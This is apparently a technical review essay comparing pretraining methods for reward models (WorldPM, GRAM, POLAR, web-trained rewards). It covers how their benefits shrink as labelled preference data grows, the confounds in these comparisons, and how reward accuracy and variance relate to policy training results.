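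### WorldPM at three sizes

For WorldPM, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on three public preference datasets, starting from either the forum-trained model or the same Qwen2.5 network without the forum stage. The datasets were HelpSteer2, with about 7,000 pairs, which the team ranked by helpfulness score; UltraFeedback, with about 100,000; and a collection from the RLHFlow project, with about 800,000. The team trained each model for at least two passes and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

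The table shows relative gains in accuracy, which the team adjusted for length and formatting. For example, a rise from 88.0% to 96.4% counts as a 9.6% gain.

| Model and test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, RewardBench 1 reasoning | 9.6% | 3.3% | 0.95% |
| 7B, RM-Bench maths | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 7B, RM-Bench code | 5.7% | 6.3% | 3.7% |
| 7B, PPE human preference | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
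| 72B, RM-Bench code | 14.1% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| 72B, RM-Bench maths | 6.8% | 5.5% | −1.8% |
| 72B, PPE maths | 10.3% | 7.4% | 4.6% |
| 72B, PPE human preference | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.2% |

Most gains shrink as labelled data grows. The gain on RewardBench 1 reasoning shrinks partly because of a ceiling effect, since the 7B model without the forum stage already scored 95.9% after 800,000 pairs. But the forum stage also removed a smaller share of the remaining errors, falling from 70% at the smallest size to 40% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

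The RM-Bench maths results don't follow this pattern for both models. The 7B model gained as much from the forum stage at 800,000 pairs as at 100,000, while the 72B model went from a clear gain to a small loss. Without the forum stage, the 72B model's maths score rose from 73.7% with UltraFeedback to 87.8% with the RLHFlow pairs, while the 7B model's rose only from 72.1% to 76.6%. Apparently the larger model, unlike the smaller one, learned from the RLHFlow labels much of what it would otherwise have learned from the forum votes.

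Single tests are noisy, so the next table gives unweighted averages across all 18 accuracy tests the team ran, calculated from its published figures. The last column shows the gain in raw scores, before the style adjustment. Gains are in percentage points and come from unrounded averages.

| Model | Labelled pairs | Without forum stage | With forum stage | Gain | Gain in raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
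| 7B | 7,000 | 75.8 | 78.5 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 7B | 100,000 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 7B | 800,000 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 72B | 7,000 | 78.0 | 81.3 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 72B | 100,000 | 79.6 | 81.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 72B | 800,000 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The 72B averages agree closely with the first prediction. Without the forum stage, this model improved by 4.0 points between 7,000 and 800,000 pairs, or about 0.59 points per doubling. At that rate, if the stage's 15 million forum votes were worth 400,000 labelled pairs, they would add 3.4, 1.4 and 0.3 points at the three dataset sizes, almost exactly the observed gains.

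The 7B model follows the same kind of curve only at the two smaller dataset sizes. If the forum stage were worth about 650,000 labelled pairs, that would account for the gains at those sizes, but it would add only 0.3 points at 800,000 pairs, where the actual gain was 1.3. With 800,000 pairs, the forum stage raised the 7B model's score on 17 of the 18 tests. It lowered the 72B model's score on seven of them.

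### Weaknesses of the size comparison

Three points are few for fitting a curve, and the datasets differ in much more than size. HelpSteer2 has careful human labels, while a language model rated the answers in UltraFeedback. Among 7B models with the forum stage, fine-tuning on 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs gave a higher score than fine-tuning on 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The HelpSteer2 model also matched the model trained on 800,000 pairs without the forum stage. Better labels could explain part of the apparent effect of quantity. Training on random subsets of one dataset would avoid this problem.

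The size of the largest dataset is also slightly uncertain. The team links to a dataset with "80K" in its name, but the paper and Qwen's model card for one of the fine-tuned versions, *WorldPM-72B-HelpSteer2*, both give 800,000. If the smaller number were right, the second and third datasets would be similar in size, and the results would provide no evidence about growth beyond 100,000 pairs.

Qwen's advice to start from WorldPM is good for a developer with 7,000 pairs. For a developer with 800,000 pairs and a 72-billion-parameter network, the average gain of 0.3 points is small enough that it could be due to chance, especially since the team reports one run per condition.

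The raw scores are stronger evidence for the forum stage in small models. On the chat part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answers contain inserted factual errors, the forum stage raised the 7B model's raw score by 25.4%, 16.2% and 17.0% at the three dataset sizes. On code, the relative gain grew with dataset size, from 3.1% to 8.9% to 10.4%. Even after 800,000 labelled pairs, the 7B model without the forum stage got only 57.0% of the chat pairs right, not far above guessing. It scored 82.2% after the style adjustment, so it could often detect the error but gave too much weight to length and formatting.

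These raw scores matter because policy training uses them. The team fits the style adjustment to the test labels, which a developer doesn't have for new answers. The labelled pairs evidently did not teach the 7B model to ignore style, but the votes partly did. This would be expected if the labels themselves favour elaborate answers, because adding more labels with the same preference can't correct it. The 72B model had less of this problem, and the forum stage slightly lowered its raw score on the same test at all three sizes of labelled data.

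There is also some evidence that fine-tuning makes the model forget part of what it learned from forum votes. Before fine-tuning, WorldPM scored around 90% on RM-Bench chat and on OffsetBias, a test with well-written answers that are wrong or off topic. After fine-tuning on the 800,000 pairs, the 72B model scored 84.5% and 87.5% respectively, close to the model that never had the forum stage. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning easily disrupts the simple features behind these scores. If so, the labels partly undid the forum stage on these tests rather than making it redundant, and mixing forum votes into the fine-tuning data might preserve more of the gain.

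The team also fine-tuned versions of the 72B model that had been trained on 5, 10 and 15 million forum votes. Much of the benefit had appeared by 5 million. With more votes, the average on PPE's correctness tests improved most steadily, while the other results fluctuated but generally improved. The team ran this experiment only with HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, so it doesn't show whether more forum votes would restore the gain at 800,000 pairs.

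### GRAM and its rivals on the same 400,000 pairs

WorldPM uses the ranking loss in both stages, whereas GRAM uses a language-modelling loss in its first. To evaluate GRAM, Wang and colleagues trained a set of reward models from Llama chat models, all on the same 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The table shows their accuracy on held-out pairs from that dataset and on two out-of-distribution benchmarks.

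| Reward model | In-distribution | RewardBench 1 | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, discriminative | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| 8B, discriminative with text loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| 8B, generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| 8B, GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| 3B, discriminative | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| 3B, discriminative with text loss | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| 3B, generative | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
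| 3B, GRAM | 70.6 | 83.6 | 81.9 |

The 8B version of GRAM beats the plain discriminative model by 11.0 points on RewardBench 1, but only a little over a third of that advantage comes from the unlabelled first stage of training. Removing this stage lowers GRAM's score by 3.9 points. The ordinary generative model, which has no such stage, already beats the discriminative model by 5.9 points, and the remaining 1.2 or so probably come from label smoothing. At 400,000 labelled pairs, the 3.9-point gain from pretraining is still substantial, and larger than any average gain that WorldPM achieved after its style adjustment.

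The models rank differently on the in-distribution test, where the discriminative models beat the ordinary generative ones at both sizes and the 8B model with the text loss comes first. Wang and colleagues argue that this isn't simply overfitting by the discriminative models, because GRAM does well on both kinds of test. In-distribution, GRAM beats the plain discriminative model at 8B and every other model at 3B.

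This reversal suggests that the advantage might shrink if larger datasets also cover more kinds of prompts, because more of the inputs a reward model scores would then resemble its training data, where generative models lose their lead. If a dataset grows only by adding pairs of the same kind, out-of-distribution inputs remain as common as before. Reinforcement learning also keeps producing new answers, so no dataset makes every input in-distribution.

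The text loss raises the 8B discriminative model's score on RewardBench 1 by 3.3 points but lowers the 3B model's by 1.6. Wang and colleagues conclude that its usefulness depends on the model. Every model in this experiment trained on each labelled pair only once, which leaves less overfitting for a regulariser to correct. That might explain a small benefit, but not the drop at 3B.

GRAM comes closest to the experiment needed to test the two predictions, because it varied both the labelled and the unlabelled data. With more labelled pairs, GRAM reached 91.6% on RewardBench 1. The paper discusses how much unlabelled data helps, but not whether it helps less when labels are plentiful.

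A comparison across GRAM's experiments suggests that the advantage shrinks as labelled data grows. The unlabelled stage added between 10.9 and 18.2 points, depending on the text, with 5,000 labelled summaries, but 3.9 points with 400,000 general pairs. However, these results come from different tests, and the weak summarisation baseline exaggerates the gains on summaries.

Other labelled data can make up for a missing first stage. Two open 8B models in the same comparison, pair-preference-model-LLaMA3-8B and Skywork-Critic, scored 90.4% and 89.0% on RewardBench 1 after training on large, high-quality labelled sets. GRAM scored 85.1%, and it scored higher than both only when it was also trained on more labels.

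### The influence of the starting network

A reward model starts from a network that has already had one pretraining stage, and often several more. If the effects of that training fade as preference data grows, the effects of an extra stage will probably fade too.

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, using the same small dataset for all of them and choosing the learning rate separately for each. Replacing the usual Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size raised the RewardBench 1 score by 3% to 14%, with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models consistently ahead. These gains are about as large as those in most experiments on pretraining stages, so a comparison between reward models built from different starting models is weak evidence about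 their objectives.

The same researchers compared reward models built from successive training stages of Llama-3.1-8B. The one built from the original model, which was trained only to continue text, scored 72.9 on RewardBench 1. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, as part of the open Tulu 3 project, the score rose to 84.2. Later preference optimisation and reinforcement learning lowered it to 81.6 and then 80.2.

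Supervised fine-tuning is a language-modelling loss on answers, much like the first half of GRAM's unlabelled stage. It added 11.3 points here, so training on answers can prepare a network to judge them. But developers who start from a chat model already have this benefit. GRAM started from chat models, and its first stage added a further 3.9 points.

Ahrabian and colleagues used about 4,500 GPU-hours on their small preference dataset and left larger ones to future work. Skywork's models provide some evidence from a much larger dataset of 26 million pairs. Networks of similar size trained on those pairs still differed by up to ten points, so the effects of earlier training had not disappeared. However, Llama-3.1-8B came first and Qwen2.5-7B last, the opposite of what the small dataset would suggest. The two projects used different labels and benchmarks, which may explain the reversal, but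 an advantage measured on a few thousand pairs does not reliably predict which network will be best after millions.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, followed one inherited trait as preference data grew. They gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, while models built on Gemma preferred words about love and relationships. The language models they were built on showed the same difference in their word probabilities.

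The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with the ranking loss on identical data. They used subsets of Unified-Feedback with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, so the source of the labels stayed the same as the amount grew. The gap between the two models narrowed with more data, and roughly 100,000 pairs offset most of it. A third model, built on Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

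Within one run on Skywork's 2024 data, the gap narrowed early and then stayed about the same for the last two thirds of training, so more passes over the same pairs would be unlikely to close it. Christian and colleagues also found that a large gap remained in models that Yang's group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs with an added text loss. A loss that preserves useful features from pretraining may also preserve unwanted preferences, although the researchers say confirming this would require a more targeted experiment.

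These results concern values expressed in single words, not accuracy. A network can keep its preference for "freedom" over "love" because few labelled pairs test it, while its judgement of maths solutions changes quickly. The results suggest that labels mainly overwrite earlier training on the questions they cover. If so, a pretraining stage should keep its advantage longest on questions that the labelled pairs rarely cover.

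### Confounds

A gain that looks like an effect of the objective could come from any of several other differences between two reward models. The table covers the four main comparisons that use labelled sets of at least 400,000 pairs. Both models in each comparison start from the same network.

| Comparison | Same labelled pairs | Same text | Same number of passes | Same input format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
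| WorldPM, with and without the forum stage | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| GRAM against the discriminative model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GRAM, with and without its first stage | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Discriminative model, with and without the text loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

WorldPM's forum stage trains on about 30 billion tokens of extra text that the other model doesn't get. One pass over 800,000 labelled pairs of similar length would cover about 1.6 billion. GRAM controls for this better because both its stages use the same 400,000 pairs, so it gets no additional text. It still trains on each pair twice, while the baselines train on each pair once. A baseline trained for two passes would show how much of the 3.9 points comes from the extra computation.

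GRAM reads both answers together, so unlike a discriminative model, it can look for the point on which they disagree. This may explain much of the 5.9-point difference between the ordinary generative and discriminative models. The pretrained output layer and the written instruction in the prompt could also contribute. Testing a model that reads both answers but ends in a new scoring layer would help separate these causes. The ablation of GRAM's first stage avoids this problem because both versions read the answers in the same way.

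Starting both models from the same network makes a comparison fair, but the result may not hold for another network. The effects of the text loss and the forum stage both varied with model size.

Several tests take their questions from published collections of maths and coding problems, which people also discuss on StackExchange, so forum training data may overlap with the benchmarks. Skywork screened its training pairs for this overlap, but WorldPM reports no such screening of its forum pairs. Any overlap there would help only the model that had the forum stage. Leaked answers could therefore explain why the 7B model's maths gain persists, but they are probably not the full explanation, because the 72B model trained on the same posts and lost its gain. In GRAM's experiments, every model trains on the same text, so overlap would affect all of them.

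The number of comparisons can also differ between the two sides. Li and colleagues kept it equal when they tested label-free image captions against curated preference pairs. They also used one labelled benchmark to choose the network layer for their scoring head, and treated that benchmark as development data rather than as evidence of transfer. Few of the text experiments handle this as carefully.

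The best-controlled comparison, in the last row of the table, gives the least consistent support for a language-modelling objective. But it tests a text loss during ranking, not a separate stage before it. The best evidence for the separate stage is GRAM's ablation, which covers only one size of labelled dataset.

### Beyond a million labelled pairs

No published study appears to have trained reward models with and without a pretraining-style objective on tens of millions of labelled pairs, though a large developer may have done so privately. Skywork used only the ranking loss at that scale, and it compared modified losses using models trained on much smaller datasets.

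Reward models trained with the ranking loss were still improving with more data at the sizes researchers have tested carefully. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two preference collections, one with 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o and the other Skywork's 80,000. Using only part of either collection lowered performance, and combining them in full raised it. Skywork found that public datasets don't always combine this well, but the RewardBench 2 result gives no sign that the ranking loss had reached its limit at 350,000 pairs.

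The two predictions differ more on larger datasets. If WorldPM's forum stage helps a 72B model as much as 400,000 more labelled pairs would, it would add about a hundredth of a point when the model is trained on 26 million pairs. If the 7B model's gain of 1.3 points comes from learning better from every pair, that gain could persist at 26 million pairs. Extrapolating from 800,000 pairs to 26 million is too uncertain to choose between the predictions, especially since the two model sizes disagree only on the largest of the three datasets.

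Supporters of pretraining could reply that the first stage should grow along with the labelled data. For a model trained on 26 million labelled pairs, a first stage as useful as another 26 million would help as much as doubling its labelled data. If the value of forum votes grew in proportion to their number, such a stage would need nearly a billion votes, and StackExchange supplied only 15 million pairs. A language model can generate as many unlabelled answers as a developer is willing to pay for. But in GRAM's experiments, most of the improvement from unlabelled pairs came from the first 200,000, so generating more of the same kind might not be enough.

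## Whether better reward models train better policies

Most of the evidence so far concerns accuracy, but developers build reward models to improve policies. An extra pretraining stage is useful only if it leads to a better policy, which it may do even without raising benchmark accuracy. WorldPM and POLAR each compare policies trained with reward models that differ only in the extra stage. GRAM has a baseline that comes close to this, while Fan and colleagues compare their web-trained model only with an untrained network and with Skywork's models.

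### Accuracy and reward variance

Liu and colleagues on the Skywork team compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench 1 and on newer benchmarks. As RewardBench 1 scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on the newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed level. Most of the newer benchmarks also measure accuracy, so this mainly shows that scores on one benchmark poorly predict scores on others. They also cite earlier studies that found weak or even inverse correlations between RewardBench 1 scores and results in best-of-n or policy training. They recommend benchmarks that correlate better with downstream results or use harder tests such as best-of-n. RewardBench 2 is harder in this sense, but that does not necessarily make it a better predictor of policy quality.

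In experiments by Fan and colleagues, the more accurate reward model did not always train the better policy. They used two of Skywork's V2 models as rewards for GRPO on MATH, a set of difficult maths problems. The 8B reward model scores more than nine points higher than the 3B one on RewardBench 2, but the 3B reward model produced better results with both policies tested. A 3-billion-parameter policy reached 43.9% with the 3B reward model and 41.9% with the 8B one, while an 8-billion-parameter policy reached 46.5% and 44.7%, respectively. On the easier GSM8K problems, the 8B reward model did better with one policy and slightly worse with the other.

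One possible reason is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study these gaps through reward variance, the variance of the scores across a policy's answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn answers. Policy training makes an answer more or less probable according to how far its score is above or below the policy's average, so if all the likely answers score nearly the same, each update is close to zero.

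Their first theorem gives a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound grows in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

and it applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score. The proof also shows that low variance prevents the updates from growing quickly later on.

Suppose a policy writes four answers with equal probability. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, in the right order, so its accuracy is 100% and its variance is 0.000125. Another scores them 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9. It ranks one of the six pairs wrongly, so its accuracy is 83%, but its variance is 0.085, which is 680 times as large. The bound's minimum time to train the policy is about nine times as long with the perfectly accurate model.

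A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly compared with some much less accurate one. With N possible answers, the faster model's accuracy can be as low as 2/N. A model has this accuracy if it ranks a single good answer above all the others and gets every other pair wrong, because 2/N of all pairs contain that answer.

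The second theorem assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable value for every answer, and both theorems assume exact gradients. Razin and colleagues report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory. They also found that training on a reward model can work better than training on the true reward if the reward model has higher variance.

Researchers must put reward models on a common scale before comparing their variances, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100. GRPO also rescales the scores within each group of answers, which should restore the size of the updates when the gaps between scores are small. But rescaling magnifies errors in the scores along with real differences. Razin and colleagues say their conclusions hold for GRPO too.

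Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's poorly, so a benchmark that ignores the policy can't identify the best reward model for every policy. Pretraining could therefore help by spreading out the scores of a particular policy's answers, even if accuracy stayed the same.

### Selecting the best of n answers

In the WorldPM paper, Wang and colleagues tested their fine-tuned reward models with best-of-64 on Arena Hard and AlpacaEval, two benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers. The 7B reward models chose among answers from a 7B chat model, and the 72B reward models chose among answers from a 72B model. The table gives the scores without and with the forum stage, after each benchmark's correction for style or length.

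| Reward model and benchmark | 7,000 labelled pairs | 100,000 labelled pairs | 800,000 labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Arena Hard | 65.1 → 70.2 | 66.2 → 70.4 | 72.8 → 74.3 |
| 7B, AlpacaEval | 40.0 → 42.1 | 44.5 → 46.1 | 46.2 → 46.3 |
| 72B, Arena Hard | 88.5 → 90.5 | 88.8 → 90.7 | 91.1 → 91.8 |
| 72B, AlpacaEval | 53.3 → 55.5 | 56.8 → 59.8 | 57.0 → 55.6 |

These comparisons use the same network and the same labelled pairs. The benefit of the forum stage again shrinks when labels are plentiful. At 800,000 pairs, the 7B model's average accuracy still rose by 1.3 points, but the answers it selected improved by only 1.5 points on Arena Hard and 0.1 on AlpacaEval. Its AlpacaEval score without the length correction fell from 53.2 to 51.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the forum stage added less because the largest labelled set was already big and good enough.

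GRAM's best-of-n test was designed to detect overoptimisation. Wang and colleagues drew up to 244 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GRAM and the baselines chose among them, and two other reward models, a proxy and an oracle, scored the chosen answers. The proxy was trained on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, the same source as the labels for GRAM and its baselines. The oracle was trained on preferences from AlpacaFarm, whose prompts are similar to the test prompts. Its score served as the measure of true quality.

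The discriminative baseline did well on the proxy score but poorly on the oracle score. The baselines' oracle scores began to fall once the KL divergence passed 3, which by the best-of-n formula corresponds to choosing the best of about 54 answers. GRAM largely avoided this decline. The result supports the GRAM method as a whole, but it is unclear how much the unlabelled stage contributed, because GRAM also differs from the discriminative baseline in architecture. The oracle also started from the same Llama network as the 8B reward models it was used to evaluate, so it may share some of their errors.

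Skywork's V2 models, which use only the ranking loss, mostly kept improving as n grew. Every model's curve rose on all five tasks in PPE's correctness test, except the 1.7B model's on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions. However, PPE has only 32 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 2.5, so the curves stop before the point where GRAM's baselines began to decline.

Fan and colleagues also used up to 32 answers per prompt when they tested two of their web-trained models on maths, instruction following and toxic language. The Skywork models did better in most settings, but the gap narrowed as the policy writing the answers grew more capable. The model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct beat at least one Skywork model in several cases. These reward models start from different networks, so the comparison is better evidence that web text can produce a usable reward model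 than that it can replace labelled pairs.

### Training policies with and without the extra stage

Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the policy changes in response to the scores. For WorldPM, the Qwen team trained two 72B reward models on the same in-house preference data, one starting from the forum-trained model and the other from a network without the forum training. The team then used each one to train the Qwen model QwQ-32B with GRPO.

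| Test of the trained policy | Without forum stage | With forum stage |
|---|---|---|
| In-house, code | 56.6 | 64.5 |
| In-house, instruction following | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| In-house, creative writing | 73.5 | 78.1 |
| In-house, maths | 60.1 | 62.4 |
| In-house, open questions | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| Arena Hard | 91.1 | 93.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 90.9 | 91.0 |

Wang and colleagues summarise the in-house gains as 4% to 8%. Code, instruction following and creative writing did gain 4 to 8 points, but maths gained only 2.3 and open questions 1.1. Creative writing improved even though more forum votes had not improved the reward models on subjective tests. However, the in-house tests follow Arena Hard's method, and Arena Hard's judge is instructed to look for concise answers. The forum-trained model also favours shorter answers, so part of the gain may come from this shared preference for brevity. The team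 describes the labels only as in-house preference data, so it is hard to tell how the result relates to the amount of labelled data.

For POLAR, Dou and colleagues trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another reinforcement-learning algorithm, and evaluated them on 20 benchmarks. With the 7B version of POLAR as the reward model, the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 47.4% to 56.3%, and that of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 64.5% to 70.5%. With a fine-tuned WorldPM-72B, the same policies reached 49.6% and 67.2%. Two conventional reward models from the InternLM2 series lowered Llama's coding score from 70.7% to about 59%.

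POLAR scored answers using a reference answer from a stronger model for every prompt, an advantage the baselines lacked. To separate the effects, the team trained InternLM3-8B-Instruct with three 7B reward models fine-tuned on the same human rankings.

| Reward model | General tasks | Instructions | Coding | Reasoning | Maths | Knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 24.1 | 62.7 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 83.1 | 60.9 | 56.5 |
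| Without pretraining or references | 31.1 | 68.3 | 76.7 | 66.2 | 83.1 | 62.1 | 59.7 |
| With references only | 31.1 | 68.3 | 79.0 | 67.5 | 83.8 | 64.1 | 60.8 |
| POLAR, with both | 37.4 | 73.3 | 79.6 | 67.9 | 85.2 | 64.5 | 63.2 |

The conventional reward model improved the policy by 3.2 points, references added 1.0, and pretraining added 2.4. With 1.8B reward models, pretraining added about 3 points. This is good evidence for a pretraining stage, although the effect is much smaller than one might expect from the Llama policy's nine-point improvement. Most of the effect came from general tasks and instruction following, where a mechanical rule is least likely to replace a reward model.

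This benefit did not show up in the preference tests, where pretraining had made almost no difference to the 7B model's average accuracy. The 1.8B version of POLAR was less accurate than the 7B model without pretraining but trained a better policy, which averaged 62.6% against 60.8%. Dou and colleagues conclude that standard preference tests do not measure everything a reward model needs.

Reward variance might explain the difference. POLAR learned to separate answers by which policy wrote them, and in the strawberry example it scored two correct answers more than seven points apart. If pretraining also spreads out the scores of a policy's ordinary answers, it could speed up the policy's training without improving the ranking of answers. Measuring the variance on a common scale, with and without pretraining, would test this.

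Another explanation is that a reward model that is good at recognising authorship may push the policy harder to imitate the stronger models that wrote the references. Dou and colleagues also fine-tuned policies directly on these references. This left InternLM3 at 56.4%, no better than before, so copying the references word for word was not enough. Reinforcement learning with a similarity score could still be a more effective way to learn from the same models.

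For GRAM, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-3.1-8B policy on example answers, then trained it with PPO. GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with those of a reference system. Before PPO, the policy won 4.6% of these comparisons. The table shows the win rates after PPO alongside the accuracy of the 8B reward models.

| Reward model | In-distribution accuracy | RewardBench 1 | Policy's win rate |
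|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative with text loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 5.3% |
| Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 6.8% |
| Generative, some parameters frozen | 65.4 | 82.6 | 8.0% |
| Generative with label smoothing | 67.9 | 80.7 | 8.8% |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 12.6% |

Here, accuracy on RewardBench 1 predicts the order of the policies except for two neighbouring models, which are swapped. In-distribution accuracy does not predict that order, since the reward model that scored highest on it trained the worst policy. Accuracy can therefore be informative when researchers measure it on unfamiliar data and compare reward models trained on the same pairs. Five models are too few to say how reliable this is.

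The generative model with label smoothing is the closest match for GRAM without its first stage. GRAM's policy had a win rate 3.8 points higher than that model's policy, or 3.2 points higher after correcting for length. GRAM also trained for an extra pass and used a different form of smoothing, so the first stage may not explain the whole difference. During PPO, proxy and oracle scores both rose with GRAM, but with the baselines, oracle scores soon began to fall while proxy scores kept rising.

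The team saved the policy every 200 steps and kept the version with the best reward score. A faulty reward model can therefore harm both the training of the policy and the choice of which version to keep. Choosing the version by human judgement might have reduced the gap.

### Web-trained rewards on maths problems

Fan and colleagues trained their reward models on web text without then fine-tuning them on human preferences, so their GRPO experiments test the unlabelled objective by itself. One control used the same Qwen network with a randomly initialised scoring layer and no reward training. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each policy solved.

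| Reward model | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Untrained 7B control | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Web-trained 7B | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork V2, 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

The 3B policy gained 15.2 points on MATH with the web-trained reward model and 13.1 with the untrained control, so training on web text accounts for 2.1 points. In the other cases it accounts for 0.7 to 1.1 points. The control's success is surprising because its scoring layer is random. However, its input features come from a capable chat model, so it may happen to give higher scores to well-formed solutions. GRPO might also make answers more regular in ways that raise the MATH score regardless of the reward.

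The web-trained model did about as well as Skywork's models on GSM8K but trailed at least one of them on MATH. A Qwen model of the same size trained on labelled pairs would be a better comparison. MATH and GSM8K also have known answers, so a developer could reward correct solutions with a simple rule. Testing policies on writing or advice would give better evidence of whether web text can replace preference labels.

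### Preferences that come with pretraining

Pretraining gives a reward model preferences as well as skills. For example, Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama tend to favour words about freedom. In their experiments, more preference data reduced such inherited differences but did not remove all of them.

These results concern the scores of single words, so they do not establish how a policy would change, though an effect is plausible. Suppose two answers are equally good on everything the labelled pairs cover, and the reward model slightly prefers the one that stresses freedom. Policy training applies that preference to every such prompt. GRPO's rescaling can strengthen the effect by turning a small score difference into a large one when the other scores are almost equal.

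A preference that a reward model learns during the forum stage can affect the final answer. Before any fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues had successive versions of WorldPM choose among 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The chosen answers became shorter as training continued, and the 72B model chose shorter ones than the 7B model. Results on Arena Hard kept improving up to about 10 million training pairs, but on AlpacaEval the 72B model did best after only 600,000. AlpacaEval's judge is instructed only to pick the answer people would prefer, with no mention of conciseness, and it tends to favour longer answers. The preference for shorter answers therefore counted as an improvement on Arena Hard and a fault on AlpacaEval.

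Dou and colleagues object that generative reward models reflect the biases of the language models that supply the judgement. POLAR partly shares this problem because its reference answers come from other developers' models. Its pretraining favours no standard of quality, but a developer's choice of references introduces one.

### What preference labels still have to supply

No amount of unlabelled text can settle what people want, because users can disagree. Suppose a reward model agrees with one user on 80% of pairs. It then agrees on only 20% with a user who has exactly the opposite preferences, so its average over the two is 50%. The average is the same for any reward model that gives no ties, however much text it was trained on, so something else has to indicate which user the policy should serve.

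Real preferences are less symmetrical than this. Hardly anyone wants wrong sums or code that crashes, and ordinary text contains plenty of evidence of these shared standards. This is one reason a chat model can judge many answers without further preference training. Preference labels are most necessary where reasonable people disagree, such as over an answer's length, tone or caution.

Developers of pretraining methods generally accept this, and POLAR, GRAM and WorldPM all allow training on labelled preferences after the first stage. In POLAR's second stage, the three ranked answers to each prompt come from the same policy, so the ranking can't depend on which policy wrote each answer, and the reward model has to learn what the annotators preferred.

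High reward variance does not remove this need either. A reward model with widely spread scores can train a policy quickly, but if the scores favour wrong answers, the policy will get worse quickly.

In WorldPM, Wang and colleagues question whether deliberate annotation is the best source of this information. They want to reduce the influence of a small number of annotators and learn more from choices people make naturally, such as votes. But votes are still human preference labels, and StackExchange voters are not a representative sample of chatbot users, so a developer would still have to decide whose choices should count.
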